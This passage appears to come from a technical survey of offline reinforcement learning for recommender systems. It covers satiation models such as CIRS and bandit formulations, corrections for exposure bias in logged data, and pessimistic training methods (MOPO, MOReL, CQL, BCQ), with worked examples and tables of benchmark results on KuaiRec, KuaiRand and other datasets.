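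To train the policy, CIRS predicts how satisfied a user would be if the new policy had chosen her recent videos. It keeps the learned interests and parameters but recalculates the overexposure effect, eₜ*, from the simulated sequence. In causal notation, this is the intervention do(Eₜ = eₜ*), which sets the effect to eₜ* regardless of the logged value. The reward is the resulting counterfactual satisfaction, ŷ/(1 + eₜ*). If the log contains only one dance clip for a user and the new policy shows her five in a row, the reward is calculated using the overexposure from all five.

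The recalculated effect also includes a scaling factor, which Gao and colleagues fixed at 10, and its own fading parameter, τ*. They chose τ and τ* by grid search, so the strength of boredom in the simulation depends partly on tuning and not only on logged user behavior.

### CIRS in two test environments

Gao and colleagues tested CIRS in VirtualTaobao and in KuaiEnv, their test environment based on KuaiRec. VirtualTaobao simulates customers of the online shop Taobao with a model trained to imitate their logged behavior. In both environments, the user's interest in an item stays fixed until a recommendation too similar to recent ones ends the interaction. The tests therefore measure how well a policy chooses rewarding items without ending the interaction, but not whether CIRS correctly predicts a gradual fall in satisfaction.

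The most informative comparison is between CIRS and the same system without the overexposure term. Both versions trained their policies with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In VirtualTaobao, with a limit of 50 rounds, the version without the term became unstable and its results worsened as training continued. CIRS had somewhat shorter interactions early on but higher rewards per round, then settled into a stable balance between the two and reached the highest cumulative reward.

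In KuaiEnv, Gao and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds and based the exit rule on only the previous video. CIRS and the version without its satiation term both reached the 100-round limit after about 160 passes of training, so the policy could learn to avoid the exit there without that term. CIRS earned more in the end because its reward per round rose further. When they cut the limit to 30 rounds in KuaiEnv, CIRS kept its lead, but with a 10-round limit in VirtualTaobao, the two versions did about equally well.

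UCB, a baseline that favors items with a high upper confidence bound, came closest to the always-A policy. It had the best results in KuaiEnv at the start of training, then settled on a few items. It finished with the highest reward per round and the shortest interactions.

CIRS lost its advantage when simulated users became quicker to leave. Once the exit rule considered four or more recent videos in KuaiEnv, or used a similarity threshold of 4 or more in VirtualTaobao, CIRS did no better than the other baselines and sometimes worse. At a setting of 5, both reinforcement-learning versions did worse than the supervised models they had learned from. Gao and colleagues attribute this to users leaving before the policy can explore. The later DORL settings use a four-video window, which is within the range where CIRS lost its advantage.

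### Planning around satiation

CIRS has no proof that its policy is close to optimal. Researchers have proved such results in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit, in which a recommender repeatedly chooses among a few options, such as film genres, and observes a reward. The standard version assumes each option has a fixed average reward, so the best policy is to find the best option and repeat it. Researchers measure a learning algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a benchmark policy.

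Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018), in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward of an option depend on its recency,

ρ = Σₖ (1/k) × [1 if the option appeared k rounds ago, otherwise 0]

where k runs from 1 to w, the length of the memory. A genre that appeared one round ago and three rounds ago has a recency of 1 + 1/3, or 1.33. The average reward is a polynomial in ρ with separate coefficients for each option, so it can rise as well as fall.

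Warlop and colleagues fitted this model to MovieLens-100k, a set of film ratings. Average ratings for comedy, action and thriller films fell steadily with recency. Ratings for drama rose at first and fell only after many recent dramas, so a straight line explained none of the variation (R² = 0.0), while a fifth-degree polynomial reached an R² of 0.86. This evidence is also observational, and the timestamps record when people submitted their ratings, not when they watched the films. People who rate films from memory, starting with their favorites, would also produce a decline.

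Even with a correct model of satiation, a policy that considers only the next reward can choose an option too often. In the two-category example, a greedy policy, which picks the clip with the highest immediate satisfaction, repeats the sequence A, A, A, B and averages 0.60. A policy that plans ahead stays with B for two more rounds, which lets satisfaction with A recover fully, and averages 0.64. Warlop and colleagues found the same pattern when one option started at a reward of 1 and lost value quickly while the other stayed near 0.5. The greedy policy chose the first option in 66 percent of rounds, compared with 57 percent for the optimal policy.

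The regret of their learning algorithm, LinUCRL, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero. The regret bound does not depend on the number of possible histories, which is 100,000 for ten genres and a memory of five rounds. The proof assumes that the recent sequence of recommendations determines the average reward through the recency formula.

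How much planning adds depends on the data. In a simulator based on MovieLens, the optimal policy averaged 3.555 stars and the greedy one 3.536. Another simulator used 15 days of records from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown users the output of two recommenders, A and B. Compared with always using A, always using B improved the results by 46 percent, the greedy policy by 61 percent and the optimal policy by 95 percent. LinUCRL reached 76 percent by the end. Both simulators were fitted to logs, so some of the optimal policy's advantage could come from errors about sequences that rarely appeared in the data.

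A second model lets satiation build up and fade without a fixed memory. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each category a satiation level

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + noise

where uₜ₋₁ is 1 if the recommender chose the category in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and φ is the share of satiation that carries over. The reward is b − λsₜ, where b is the base reward and λ the strength of the effect. With b = 3, λ = 3, φ = 0.5 and no noise, four consecutive recommendations earn 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. After two rounds without the category, the reward is back to about 2.3.

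Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal when all categories have the same parameters and there is no noise. The policy then simply rotates through the categories, so a recommender could choose optimally without knowing the parameters. When categories differ, the greedy policy can be suboptimal. In their counterexample with two categories, it recommends the better one in every round except the last, when it recommends the other. Recommending the other category one round earlier and returning to the better one in the last round gives more total reward.

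Planning over the whole interaction becomes slow as the interaction gets longer. With five categories and 30 rounds, finding the best sequence took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of up to 15 rounds took less than two seconds and achieved nearly as much reward.

When the parameters are unknown, Liu and colleagues' algorithm first recommends each category many times in a row, estimates how quickly satiation builds and fades, and then plans with those estimates. Its regret over T rounds, relative to a planner with limited lookahead, grows roughly as T^(2/3). With five categories and 1,000 rounds, the first stage recommends each category about 20 times in a row. These runs provide the repetition that an alternating log lacks, but a real user might leave before the stage ends. The model also treats categories as independent, although Liu and colleagues note that a diner tired of one pizzeria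 would probably avoid another.

### Planning when users can leave

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies users who may leave for good. In each round the recommender chooses a category, and the user clicks with probability P. If she doesn't click, she leaves with probability Λ. The return is the number of clicks before she leaves.

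When all users have the same probabilities, the best policy always recommends the category with the largest value of

P / (Λ(1 − P))

Suppose a user clicks with probability P in each round and, after not clicking, leaves with probability Λ. The interaction then lasts 1/(Λ(1 − P)) rounds on average, and each round earns P clicks on average. A category with P = 0.5 and Λ = 0.5 earns 2 clicks per user, while one with P = 0.4 and Λ = 0.1 earns about 6.7. A recommender that relies on a user model predicting only clicks would choose the first category because its click probability is higher.

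Ben-Porat and colleagues also consider two types of user and two categories, where a user leaves the first time she doesn't click. The recommender cannot observe her type, but each click gives some evidence of it. In their example, 40 percent of users click on category 1 with probability 0.5 and on category 2 with probability 0.4. For the other 60 percent, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.39. The best policy starts with category 2, which suits the majority, and switches to category 1 after several clicks, because a user who has stayed that long is more likely than a new user to be of the first type. Switching adds only about 0.00001 clicks per user compared with always recommending category 2, but the total loss from never switching grows in proportion to the number of users.

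With two types and two categories, they prove that some optimal policy switches at most once. Their algorithm uses this result to limit the number of policies it compares, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of users. They leave open how to achieve low regret with more categories, or when a user might stay after not clicking.

In the departing bandits model, users may leave, but repetition does not satiate them. A given user is as likely to click on a category after 50 recommendations as after one, so always recommending the same category can be optimal. In rebounding bandits, satisfaction falls with repetition, but users never leave. The proofs for these two models therefore don't cover users who leave because they are bored, which is the behavior that KuaiEnv's exit rule imitates.

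## Correcting exposure bias in the user model

A user model that includes satiation still learns from logged responses, and users can respond only to items that the platform showed them. The logging policy picked those items because it predicted that the user would like them or because they were already popular. Exposure bias is the resulting distortion in the log. On services where users decide what to rate, their choices also skew the log. *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in the Yahoo song data, five-star ratings make up 24.6 percent of the ratings that users volunteered but only 2.6 percent of those they gave to randomly chosen songs.

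### How a log overstates appeal

Suppose four people would give three clips the ratings below, and the log contains only the ratings in bold.

| | Dance | Cooking | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **5** | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | **4** | **4** | 1 |
| Chloe | **3** | 1 | **5** |
| Dev | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| True average | 3.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average in the log | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The logged ratings average 4.2, while all 12 ratings average about 2.6. The log also ranks the clips incorrectly, with the football clip averaging highest because its only logged viewer is a fan. Dev has no logged ratings, so a user model would have to predict his tastes largely from other people's. It would probably recommend the football clip, which he would rate 1, over the dance clip, which he would rate 3.

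Huang and colleagues show that the expected average rating in a log is too high whenever people are more likely to rate items they like. Popularity can also distort the average, because the extra ratings that popular items receive pull it up if those items are better than the rest and down if they are worse.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The propensity p(u, i) is the probability that the log contains user u's response to item i. Inverse propensity weighting gives each logged response a weight of 1/p, so a response counts more if it was unlikely to enter the log. The weighted loss for fitting a user model is

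L = (1/NM) Σ δ(u, i) / p(u, i)

where N is the number of users, M is the number of items, and δ(u, i) is the prediction error, such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The sum runs over the logged pairs. A pair enters the log with probability p and then contributes δ/p, so on average it contributes δ. The expected weighted loss therefore equals the loss that researchers would calculate if every user had rated every item.

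The same weights can correct an average rating. Suppose 20 of 100 users are fans who would rate a clip 5, and the other 80 would rate it 2, for a true average of 2.6. The logging policy shows the clip to each fan with probability 0.5 and to everyone else with probability 0.05. A typical log then contains 10 fans and 4 others, whose ratings average 4.14. With weights of 2 for fans and 20 for the others, the estimate is

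(10 × 5 × 2 + 4 × 2 × 20) / 100 = 2.6

This estimate is right on average but varies a lot between logs. Each non-fan in the log adds 0.4, so a log with two non-fans instead of four gives 1.8 and a log with six gives 3.4. The standard deviation is about 0.8. If the propensity for non-fans were 0.005, each would have a weight of 200 and add 4 to the estimate. About two-thirds of logs would then contain no non-fans and give an estimate of about 1, while a log with one non-fan would give about 5. The standard deviation would be about 2.5.

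Clipping limits this variance by capping the weights, but the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be right on average. With a cap of 20, the standard deviation in the second case falls from 2.5 to about 0.3, and the average estimate falls from 2.6 to about 1.2. The typical (root-mean-square) error still improves, from 2.5 to 1.5.

Platforms rarely record propensities, so researchers usually estimate them. For the Yahoo data, Huang and colleagues used a naive Bayes method, which compares how common each rating is in the log and among randomly chosen songs. Volunteered ratings cover about 2 percent of all user-song pairs. By Bayes' rule, the log contains about 18 percent of the five-star ratings that users would give, but only 1.5 percent of the lower ones. A five-star rating gets a weight of about 5, and lower ratings get about 66 on average. This calculation requires some random exposure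 data. For Coat, Huang and colleagues instead used logistic regression on user and product features to predict which pairs had ratings, which assumes that the recorded features explain why some ratings are missing.

### Doubly robust estimation

Another way to correct the log is to have a model guess the missing responses, though errors in the guesses then bias the result. Doubly robust estimation combines the guesses with propensity weighting. For an average rating, the estimate is

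(1/N) Σ [ŷ(u) + o(u) × (y(u) − ŷ(u)) / p(u)]

where ŷ(u) is the guess for user u, y(u) is the actual rating, and o(u) is 1 if the log contains that rating and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all users. The same formula works for fitting a user model, with prediction errors in place of ratings.

Suppose that, in the first version of the example, a model predicts a rating of 4.5 for each fan and 2.5 for everyone else, for an average of 2.9. The 10 logged fans have a weight of 2 each, and their ratings are 0.5 above the predictions. The 4 logged non-fans have a weight of 20 each, and their ratings are 0.5 below. The correction is therefore (10 × 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 20 × 0.5)/100 = −0.3, which brings the estimate to 2.6 again. Its standard deviation is about 0.2, compared with 0.8 for weighting alone, because the large weights now multiply small errors.

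The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the guesses are right. If both are wrong, some bias remains. For example, if researchers overestimate the propensity for non-fans as 0.10 and give them a weight of 10, the doubly robust estimate would average 2.8 and weighting alone would average 1.8. The doubly robust estimate is closer to the true value of 2.6.

### Adjusting for popularity

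Popularity can be a confounder, a common cause of both exposure and response. A clip that is trending gets more displays, and people may also be more inclined to click on it because it is trending. Causal adjustment estimates the response at each level of popularity and then averages over the levels:

P(click | do(show i to u)) = Σ P(click | u, i, z) × P(z)

The sum runs over the popularity levels z, and P(z) is how often each level occurs, regardless of how many times the logging policy displayed items at that level.

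Suppose a clip trends one week in ten. Users click on it 50 percent of the time when it is trending and 20 percent otherwise. If the logging policy makes 90 percent of its displays during trending weeks, the click rate in the log is 47 percent. The adjusted rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 23 percent. This is the right figure for a week chosen at random, but if the recommender has data showing that the clip is trending, the right figure is 50 percent.

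The adjustment assumes that the log records every common cause of exposure and response. If a television program made people want football clips and also led the platform to promote those clips, adjusting for popularity might not remove the program's effect. Estimated propensities can be wrong for the same reason.

All of these methods also assume that every relevant response had some chance of entering the log. If the logging policy never showed the clip to non-fans, every log would consist of fives, however much the other 80 users disliked it. Weighting cannot recover a response with a propensity of zero, and a doubly robust estimate would use only the model's predictions for those users. A recommender that always shows its top-ranked items gives most user-item pairs a propensity of zero. Random exposure, as in KuaiRand, avoids this for the items in the random pool.

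### Training policies in a debiased simulator

Huang and colleagues used propensity weighting to build SOFA, a simulator for training recommendation policies. They fitted its user model, a matrix factorization, with the weighted loss. A simulated user clicks on an item if the predicted rating is above 3 and skips it otherwise, and always skips repeated items. During training, the reward is 1 for a click and −2 for a skip. Each interaction lasts ten rounds.

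Huang and colleagues judged simulators by the policies they produced, whereas earlier studies had judged them by how well they predicted logged feedback. They used Q-learning to train one policy in SOFA and another with an identical network in the same simulator without weighting. They then ran both policies in a third simulator, built from ratings of randomly chosen items, and counted the clicks. Since each user had rated few random items, one version of the test restricted the policy to items the user had rated, and the other filled in the missing ratings with a model fitted to the ratings of random items.

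Weighting improved the predicted ratings. On Yahoo, the mean squared error on randomly chosen songs fell from 2.26 to 1.52, and the simulator's accuracy in predicting clicks and skips rose from 76 to 89 percent. On Coat, the mean squared error fell from 1.22 to 1.13, while accuracy on clicks and skips stayed at about 83 percent.

The policy trained in the unweighted simulator collected more clicks than the SOFA policy throughout training, but fewer in most of the tests. Its lower test results show that the unweighted model's errors led it to choose worse items. The extra clicks during training are not enough alone to show model exploitation, because simulated users in the unweighted simulator click more often whatever the policy recommends.

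The exception was the restricted test on Yahoo, where the policies barely differed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the permitted songs were too unlike the ones the policies would have chosen. The design also left little room for a difference. Each user had rated only ten random songs and the interaction lasted ten rounds, so any policy that avoided repeats would have recommended all ten by the end. A weakness of the unrestricted test is that most of its "real" ratings are themselves predictions from a model fitted to about 1 percent of the possible pairs.

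Huang and colleagues also created synthetic data for 300 users and 300 items, for which they knew every true rating. They varied the strength of the bias toward high ratings from 0, where ratings entered the log at random, to 1. The SOFA policy earned more clicks than the unweighted one when the bias was above 0.5. Below 0.5, it did about as well over five rounds but worse over ten. They attribute this to the variance of the weights and to low ratings receiving too much weight, which made the simulated users too negative.

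Click accuracy did not reliably predict these results. The weighted model had higher click accuracy even at some of the lower bias levels where the SOFA policy did worse. Only 8.8 percent of the true ratings in the synthetic data were high enough to produce a click, so a simulator that always predicted a skip would have been right 91.2 percent of the time, more often than the weighted model at the strongest bias (90.1 percent). Such a simulator would be useless for training because every policy would earn the same reward.

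Results from a debiased simulator can also depend on the dataset. In *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation*, Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2022) used SOFA to retest an earlier finding that attention-based state trackers work best. The finding held on Yahoo but not on Coat. These were the only two public datasets they knew of with the random ratings the simulator needs.

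### Popularity that changes over time

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* that earlier corrections wrongly treat popularity as constant. Pumpkins and Christmas trees may be equally popular over a year, but pumpkins peak at Thanksgiving and the trees at Christmas. A correction based on the yearly average would reduce the weight of pumpkins too much at Christmas, when few people buy them.

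They also criticize negative sampling, which trains a model on items with no recorded response as if the user had disliked them. Since unpopular items have the fewest responses, this labels many items that users would like as disliked and strengthens popularity bias.

The iDMIR method predicts a user's response from the item, its current popularity, the user's changing preferences and other context. The preferences and context are hidden variables that the model infers partly from the behavior of the user's friends. For the policy, iDMIR splits the user's history into liked and disliked items, encodes each list with the same network, and subtracts one result from the other. Items with unknown responses appear in neither list.

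Li and colleagues prove that the model can recover the hidden preferences, up to a rescaling of each one, if the causal graph is correct, the preferences have a smooth probability distribution, friends' behavior varies enough, and the function from hidden variables to feedback is invertible. For n preference dimensions, the proof requires 2n + 1 sufficiently different states of the social network, which is 129 for 64 dimensions. The implementation does not meet these conditions, because it treats each user's preferences as a single point instead of a smooth distribution, and a yes-or-no response cannot determine many hidden variables.

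After training the policy, iDMIR also refits the user model to the simulated interactions. These contain the model's own predictions, so they add no information about real users and could reinforce its errors.

The experiments used data from the review sites Ciao, Epinions and Yelp. The table gives the hit ratio for the top 20 positions, which measures how often simulated users accept the recommendations. The first four methods do not use reinforcement learning.

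| Method | Correction | Ciao | Epinions | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | None | 0.228 | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| MF-IPS | Propensity weighting | 0.264 | 0.197 | 0.198 |
| MRDR-DL | Doubly robust | 0.268 | 0.222 | 0.179 |
| PDA | Popularity adjustment | 0.266 | 0.205 | 0.284 |
| SOFA | Propensity-weighted simulator | 0.334 | 0.295 | 0.407 |
| PDQ | Reweighted simulator | 0.409 | 0.529 | 0.632 |
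| iDMIR | Changing popularity, no negative sampling | 0.500 | 0.572 | 0.641 |

None of the three corrections that do not use reinforcement learning consistently outperformed the other two. Li and colleagues attribute the weak results of propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation to high variance, hidden confounders and the difficulty of estimating propensities. The methods also use different underlying models, so the table does not isolate the effect of each correction.

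A larger problem is that Li and colleagues built the test environment by fitting an ordinary matrix factorization to the logs. The "true" preferences in the test may therefore contain the same exposure bias that iDMIR is meant to remove, so a method that recovered people's actual preferences could score worse. The test environment also has no seasonal changes in popularity. In a separate comparison on Ciao, most of the reinforcement-learning methods did better without negative sampling, which supports the criticism of it, but that comparison used the same kind of test.

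### Propensity weighting on KuaiRec and KuaiRand

The DORL study tests the correction with more independent data. Gao and colleagues added propensity weighting to a DeepFM user model, trained an actor-critic policy against it, and compared the results with those of MBPO, the plain training loop.

| Dataset | User model | Cumulative reward | Reward per round | Length | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
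| KuaiRec | Unweighted (MBPO) | 12.04 | 0.770 | 15.6 | 0.362 |
| KuaiRec | Propensity-weighted | 12.83 | 0.767 | 16.7 | 0.215 |
| KuaiRand | Unweighted (MBPO) | 10.93 | 0.431 | 25.3 | 0.306 |
| KuaiRand | Propensity-weighted | 3.63 | 0.216 | 16.8 | 0.201 |

The gain on KuaiRec is smaller than the reported variation of about 1.3 in each cumulative reward. It also came entirely from longer interactions, since the reward per round did not improve. The weighted policy recommended fewer videos from the dominating categories, which may have helped it avoid the exit rule.

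On KuaiRand, weighting halved the click rate and shortened the interactions. Gao and colleagues attribute this to high variance, and the difference in data density fits their explanation. The KuaiRec training log covers 16.3 percent of user-video pairs, so a pair with average propensity would have a weight of about 6. KuaiRand's log covers 0.7 percent, which gives a weight of about 140, and rarely shown videos would have much larger weights. Badly estimated propensities could also produce this result, and the comparison does not distinguish between the two causes.

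### Why policies can exploit an unbiased model

The optimizer's curse applies even to unbiased predictions, and propensity weighting can make it worse by increasing the variance.

Suppose 100 items all have a true reward of 0.50. An uncorrected model overrates every item by 0.10 and has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its highest prediction averages about 0.73. A corrected model has no average bias, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.20, so its highest prediction averages about 1.00. The correction removed a uniform bias that had no effect on the ranking, but it increased the random errors. If the items differed in quality, the corrected model would also rank a poor item first more often.

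The weighted loss does not guarantee unbiased predictions. Its estimate of a model's error is correct on average if the model is fixed in advance, but fitting selects the parameters with the lowest loss on one particular log. When the weights are large, a few unusual responses can determine those parameters.

The loss also counts all user-item pairs equally. If a model overrates 1 percent of items by 0.5 and predicts the rest perfectly, its mean squared error is only 0.0025, but those few items may be the ones the policy recommends most. Reweighting individual responses does not make the user model account for the effect of repetition, as CIRS does.

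During training, the policy receives the predicted reward but no measure of how much data supports it. A prediction of 0.9 based on one heavily weighted response therefore counts as much as the same prediction based on hundreds of responses.

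## Pessimistic training: penalizing uncertainty and staying near the logs

Pessimistic methods account for how little evidence the log may contain about a recommendation. The lower-bound rule that Jeunen and Goethals tested does this for one recommendation at a time. Over a whole interaction, a method can penalize the predicted reward, lower the estimated value of a choice, or restrict the policy to items that the logging policy often chose.

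Suppose the log contains 100 displays of three clips to users in the same state.

| | Dance | Cooking | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of logged displays | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Estimated reward | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| True reward | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The uncertainty is an upper bound on how far the estimate can be from the true reward. Without pessimism, the policy recommends the football clip and receives a reward of 0.50, although the cooking clip would yield 0.78.

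### Penalizing the reward

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), the method of Yu and colleagues, trains the policy on a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) is the uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, the three clips score 0.68, 0.75 and 0.45, so the policy recommends the cooking clip. Any λ between about 0.33 and 3.3 gives the same choice. Below that range the football clip still wins. Above it the dance clip wins, because the penalty on the cooking clip outweighs its higher reward.

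MOPO's guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the model's error. Gao and colleagues state the condition for recommenders using the one-step mismatch G from the telescoping lemma:

λu(s, a) ≥ |G(s, a)| for every state and item

If this holds, the penalized simulated return of any policy π is at most its real return J(π) and at least J(π) − 2λε(π), where ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of the uncertainties that π meets in simulation. Training selects the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return, so

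J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [J(π) − 2λε(π)]

In the example with λ = 1, the expression in brackets is 0.66 for the dance clip, 0.68 for the cooking clip and −0.50 for the football clip. The bound therefore guarantees a real reward of at least 0.68, and the policy's actual reward is 0.78.

The bound means that the trained policy does almost as well as any policy that stays where the user model is reliable. The logging policy should be one of these, so MOPO should not do much worse than the recommender that produced the log. The bound guarantees little about excellent items that the log barely covers. For example, if the football clip's true reward were 0.95, MOPO would still choose the cooking clip.

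To use the bound, a practitioner must find a valid u and a suitable λ. The log alone is not enough to check whether u is valid, because that depends on responses the log does not contain. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical uncertainty estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They treat λ as a setting to tune, with a larger value if the estimate understates the error. Gao and colleagues tuned their methods by grid search in the two test environments, but a platform with only a log has no such environment.

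Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of logs from simulated robots. MOPO scored higher than the unpenalized MBPO in 11 of 12 settings, though some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. It scored lower than the best model-free methods on logs from a single half-trained policy. Yu and colleagues suspect these logs contained too little variety for the model to generalize. A recommender whose logs come from a narrow policy could have the same problem.

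### Ending the interaction in unknown regions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's next-state probabilities are guaranteed to be within a distance α of the real ones. In simulation, an unknown pair leads to a permanent state called HALT, where every later round has a reward of −κ.

With an uncertainty threshold of 0.2, only the football clip in the example is unknown. If κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, recommending it has a simulated return of 0.95 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −8.05. The policy therefore chooses the cooking clip, whose reward MOReL leaves at 0.80. MOPO would subtract the football clip's penalty once, and the policy could then return to familiar items. Yu and colleagues consider this a potential advantage of a gradual penalty, since a few risky choices may be worth making.

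MOReL's bound depends on how soon the best possible policy reaches an unknown pair. Suppose the model is accurate on known pairs, the distribution of starting states is right, and planning is perfect. The trained policy then loses at most

(2r_max / (1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ]

compared with the best policy, where r_max is the largest reward and T is the round in which the best policy first makes an unknown choice. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.85 for T = 30 and about 7 for T = 10. The largest possible return is 10, so the bound says little if users' favorite items are mostly missing from the log. Kidambi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for all offline algorithms that matches theirs up to logarithmic factors, so no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

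Their analysis assumes a known reward function, but in recommendation the reward is the main thing the user model has to predict. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward.

A simpler version stops the simulation at an unknown pair and gives no further reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of zero. Since clicks and watch ratios are never negative, the policy loses all the reward it would have received later. In the last permitted round, however, there are no later rewards to lose, so the policy would again choose the football clip. Penalizing the unknown choice itself avoids this. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MOReL's practical version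 applies a penalty of r_max whenever the disagreement among several models exceeds a threshold.

### Lowering estimated values

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, needs no user model. It learns the value Q(s, a) of each choice from the log by minimizing

α(E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

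The first term is a regularizer, and α sets its strength. It is based on the average estimated value of items drawn from a distribution μ, which favors items with high estimated values, minus the average for items drawn from the logging policy β. Minimizing it lowers the estimated values of items that look good but rarely appear in the log, and raises those of common items. The second term is the usual error, measured against a target equal to the logged reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

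In a common version, μ gives each item a weight proportional to exp(Q). If the three clips are the options for the last round of an interaction, the solution satisfies

Q(a) = y(a) − α(μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

where y(a) is the average logged reward, which in this example equals the estimated reward in the table. With α = 0.05, the values are 0.72 for the dance clip, 0.80 for the cooking clip and 0.37 for the football clip. The football clip has 25 percent of the weight under μ but only 2 percent of the logged displays, so it loses 0.58. CQL chooses the cooking clip. With α = 0.5 it would choose the dance clip, because a strong regularizer makes the ranking follow the logged shares.

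Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated average value of a policy does not exceed its true value. Estimates for individual items can still be too high, as the dance clip's is here. The required α falls as the log grows. The proof also assumes that, in each logged state, the logging policy sometimes chooses each available action. A recommender with thousands of items is far from meeting this assumption.

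Too much pessimism can also make a policy worse than the one that produced the log. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by using longer stretches of each logged sequence, whereas standard CQL uses one logged reward and then an estimate. This brings the learned values closer to the logging policy's real ones. They prove that their method does at least as well as the logging policy and comes close to the optimal one, and they report consistent gains over single-step methods on D4RL. Those tests involve simulated robots, so it is unclear whether the method would work with the short, sparse sequences in recommendation logs.

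### Restricting the policy

Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) leaves the values alone and limits which items the policy may choose. The version for separate items trains a network to estimate the logging policy, β(a | s). The policy may choose item a only if

β(a | s) / max over b of β(b | s) > τ

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. It then takes the permitted item with the highest estimated value, and the learning targets use the same restriction.

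In the example, the ratios are 1 for the dance clip, 0.63 for the cooking clip and 0.03 for the football clip. With τ = 0.3, BCQ excludes the football clip and chooses the cooking clip. With τ = 0.7, only the dance clip remains. At τ = 0, BCQ allows every item with a nonzero estimated probability, and as τ approaches 1, the policy repeats the most common logged choice.

When the user model generalizes well, MOPO can recommend items that the model-free methods avoid. Suppose the catalogue has a second cooking clip that was displayed only once in the logs. Because the user model has learned from many similar clips, it predicts a reward of 0.90 with an uncertainty of only 0.05. MOPO scores the clip at 0.85 and recommends it. BCQ excludes the clip, and CQL sharply lowers the clip's value unless CQL's network also generalizes from the similar clips.

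Yu and colleagues tested this kind of generalization with a simulated robot. The log recorded the robot running, and they rewarded it for jumping while it ran. MOPO's policy averaged a return of about 4,017, more than twice the best return in the log (1,809). The best model-free method they tested reached about 1,070. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework that can combine MOPO's penalty, MOReL's early ending and COMBO, a value-lowering method.

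### Results on KuaiRec and KuaiRand

Gao and colleagues compared MOPO, CQL and BCQ with plain MBPO in their study of DORL.

| Dataset | Method | Cumulative reward | Reward per round | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | MBPO | 12.04 | 0.770 | 15.6 |
| KuaiRec | MOPO | 11.43 | 0.892 | 12.8 |
| KuaiRec | CQL | 2.51 | 0.684 | 3.2 |
| KuaiRec | BCQ | 2.12 | 0.708 | 3.0 |
| KuaiRand | MBPO | 10.93 | 0.431 | 25.3 |
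| KuaiRand | MOPO | 10.93 | 0.437 | 25.0 |
| KuaiRand | CQL | 2.03 | 0.226 | 9.0 |
| KuaiRand | BCQ | 0.85 | 0.425 | 2.0 |

MOPO's penalty did not raise the cumulative reward on either dataset. On KuaiRec it improved the reward per round but shortened the interactions, which Gao and colleagues attribute to a concentration on popular categories.

CQL and BCQ did far worse than either model-based method. CQL often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, which included robot control and video games, but that success did not carry over. BCQ's interactions on KuaiRec lasted three rounds with no variation, and CQL's on KuaiRand lasted nine, which suggests that each policy showed nearly every user the same sequence. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of pessimism, because CQL and BCQ also lacked a user model to generate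 more interactions.

### Virtual Taobao's limit on actions

BCQ needs an estimate of the logging policy. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) used a cruder method to stay near the log. They fitted simulated shoppers to about 400 million records from Taobao's product search, and the CIRS study later used these shoppers as a test environment. An action in the simulator is a vector that determines how the search engine ranks products, and the reward is 1 for a purchase.

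Shi and colleagues found that a powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm could do well in the simulator and poorly in the real shop. The simulator was more accurate when the new policy resembled the old one, but a policy too close to the old one would bring little improvement. They could not measure the distance between the two policies directly because, in practice, the old policy is unavailable. They did notice that most logged action vectors had a small norm, or length, so they reduced the reward for longer ones:

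r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

In this formula, ρ is the strength of the penalty and μ is the norm at which it starts. They set ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, so a purchase after an action with a norm of 0.51 counts as 0.67 instead of 1.

They then tested the policies on real Taobao customers. Policies trained with the constraint always led to more sales than policies trained without it, by both number and total value of goods. In separate comparisons, the constrained policy led to purchases on 10.1 percent of result pages, compared with 9.6 and 9.8 percent for two supervised methods.

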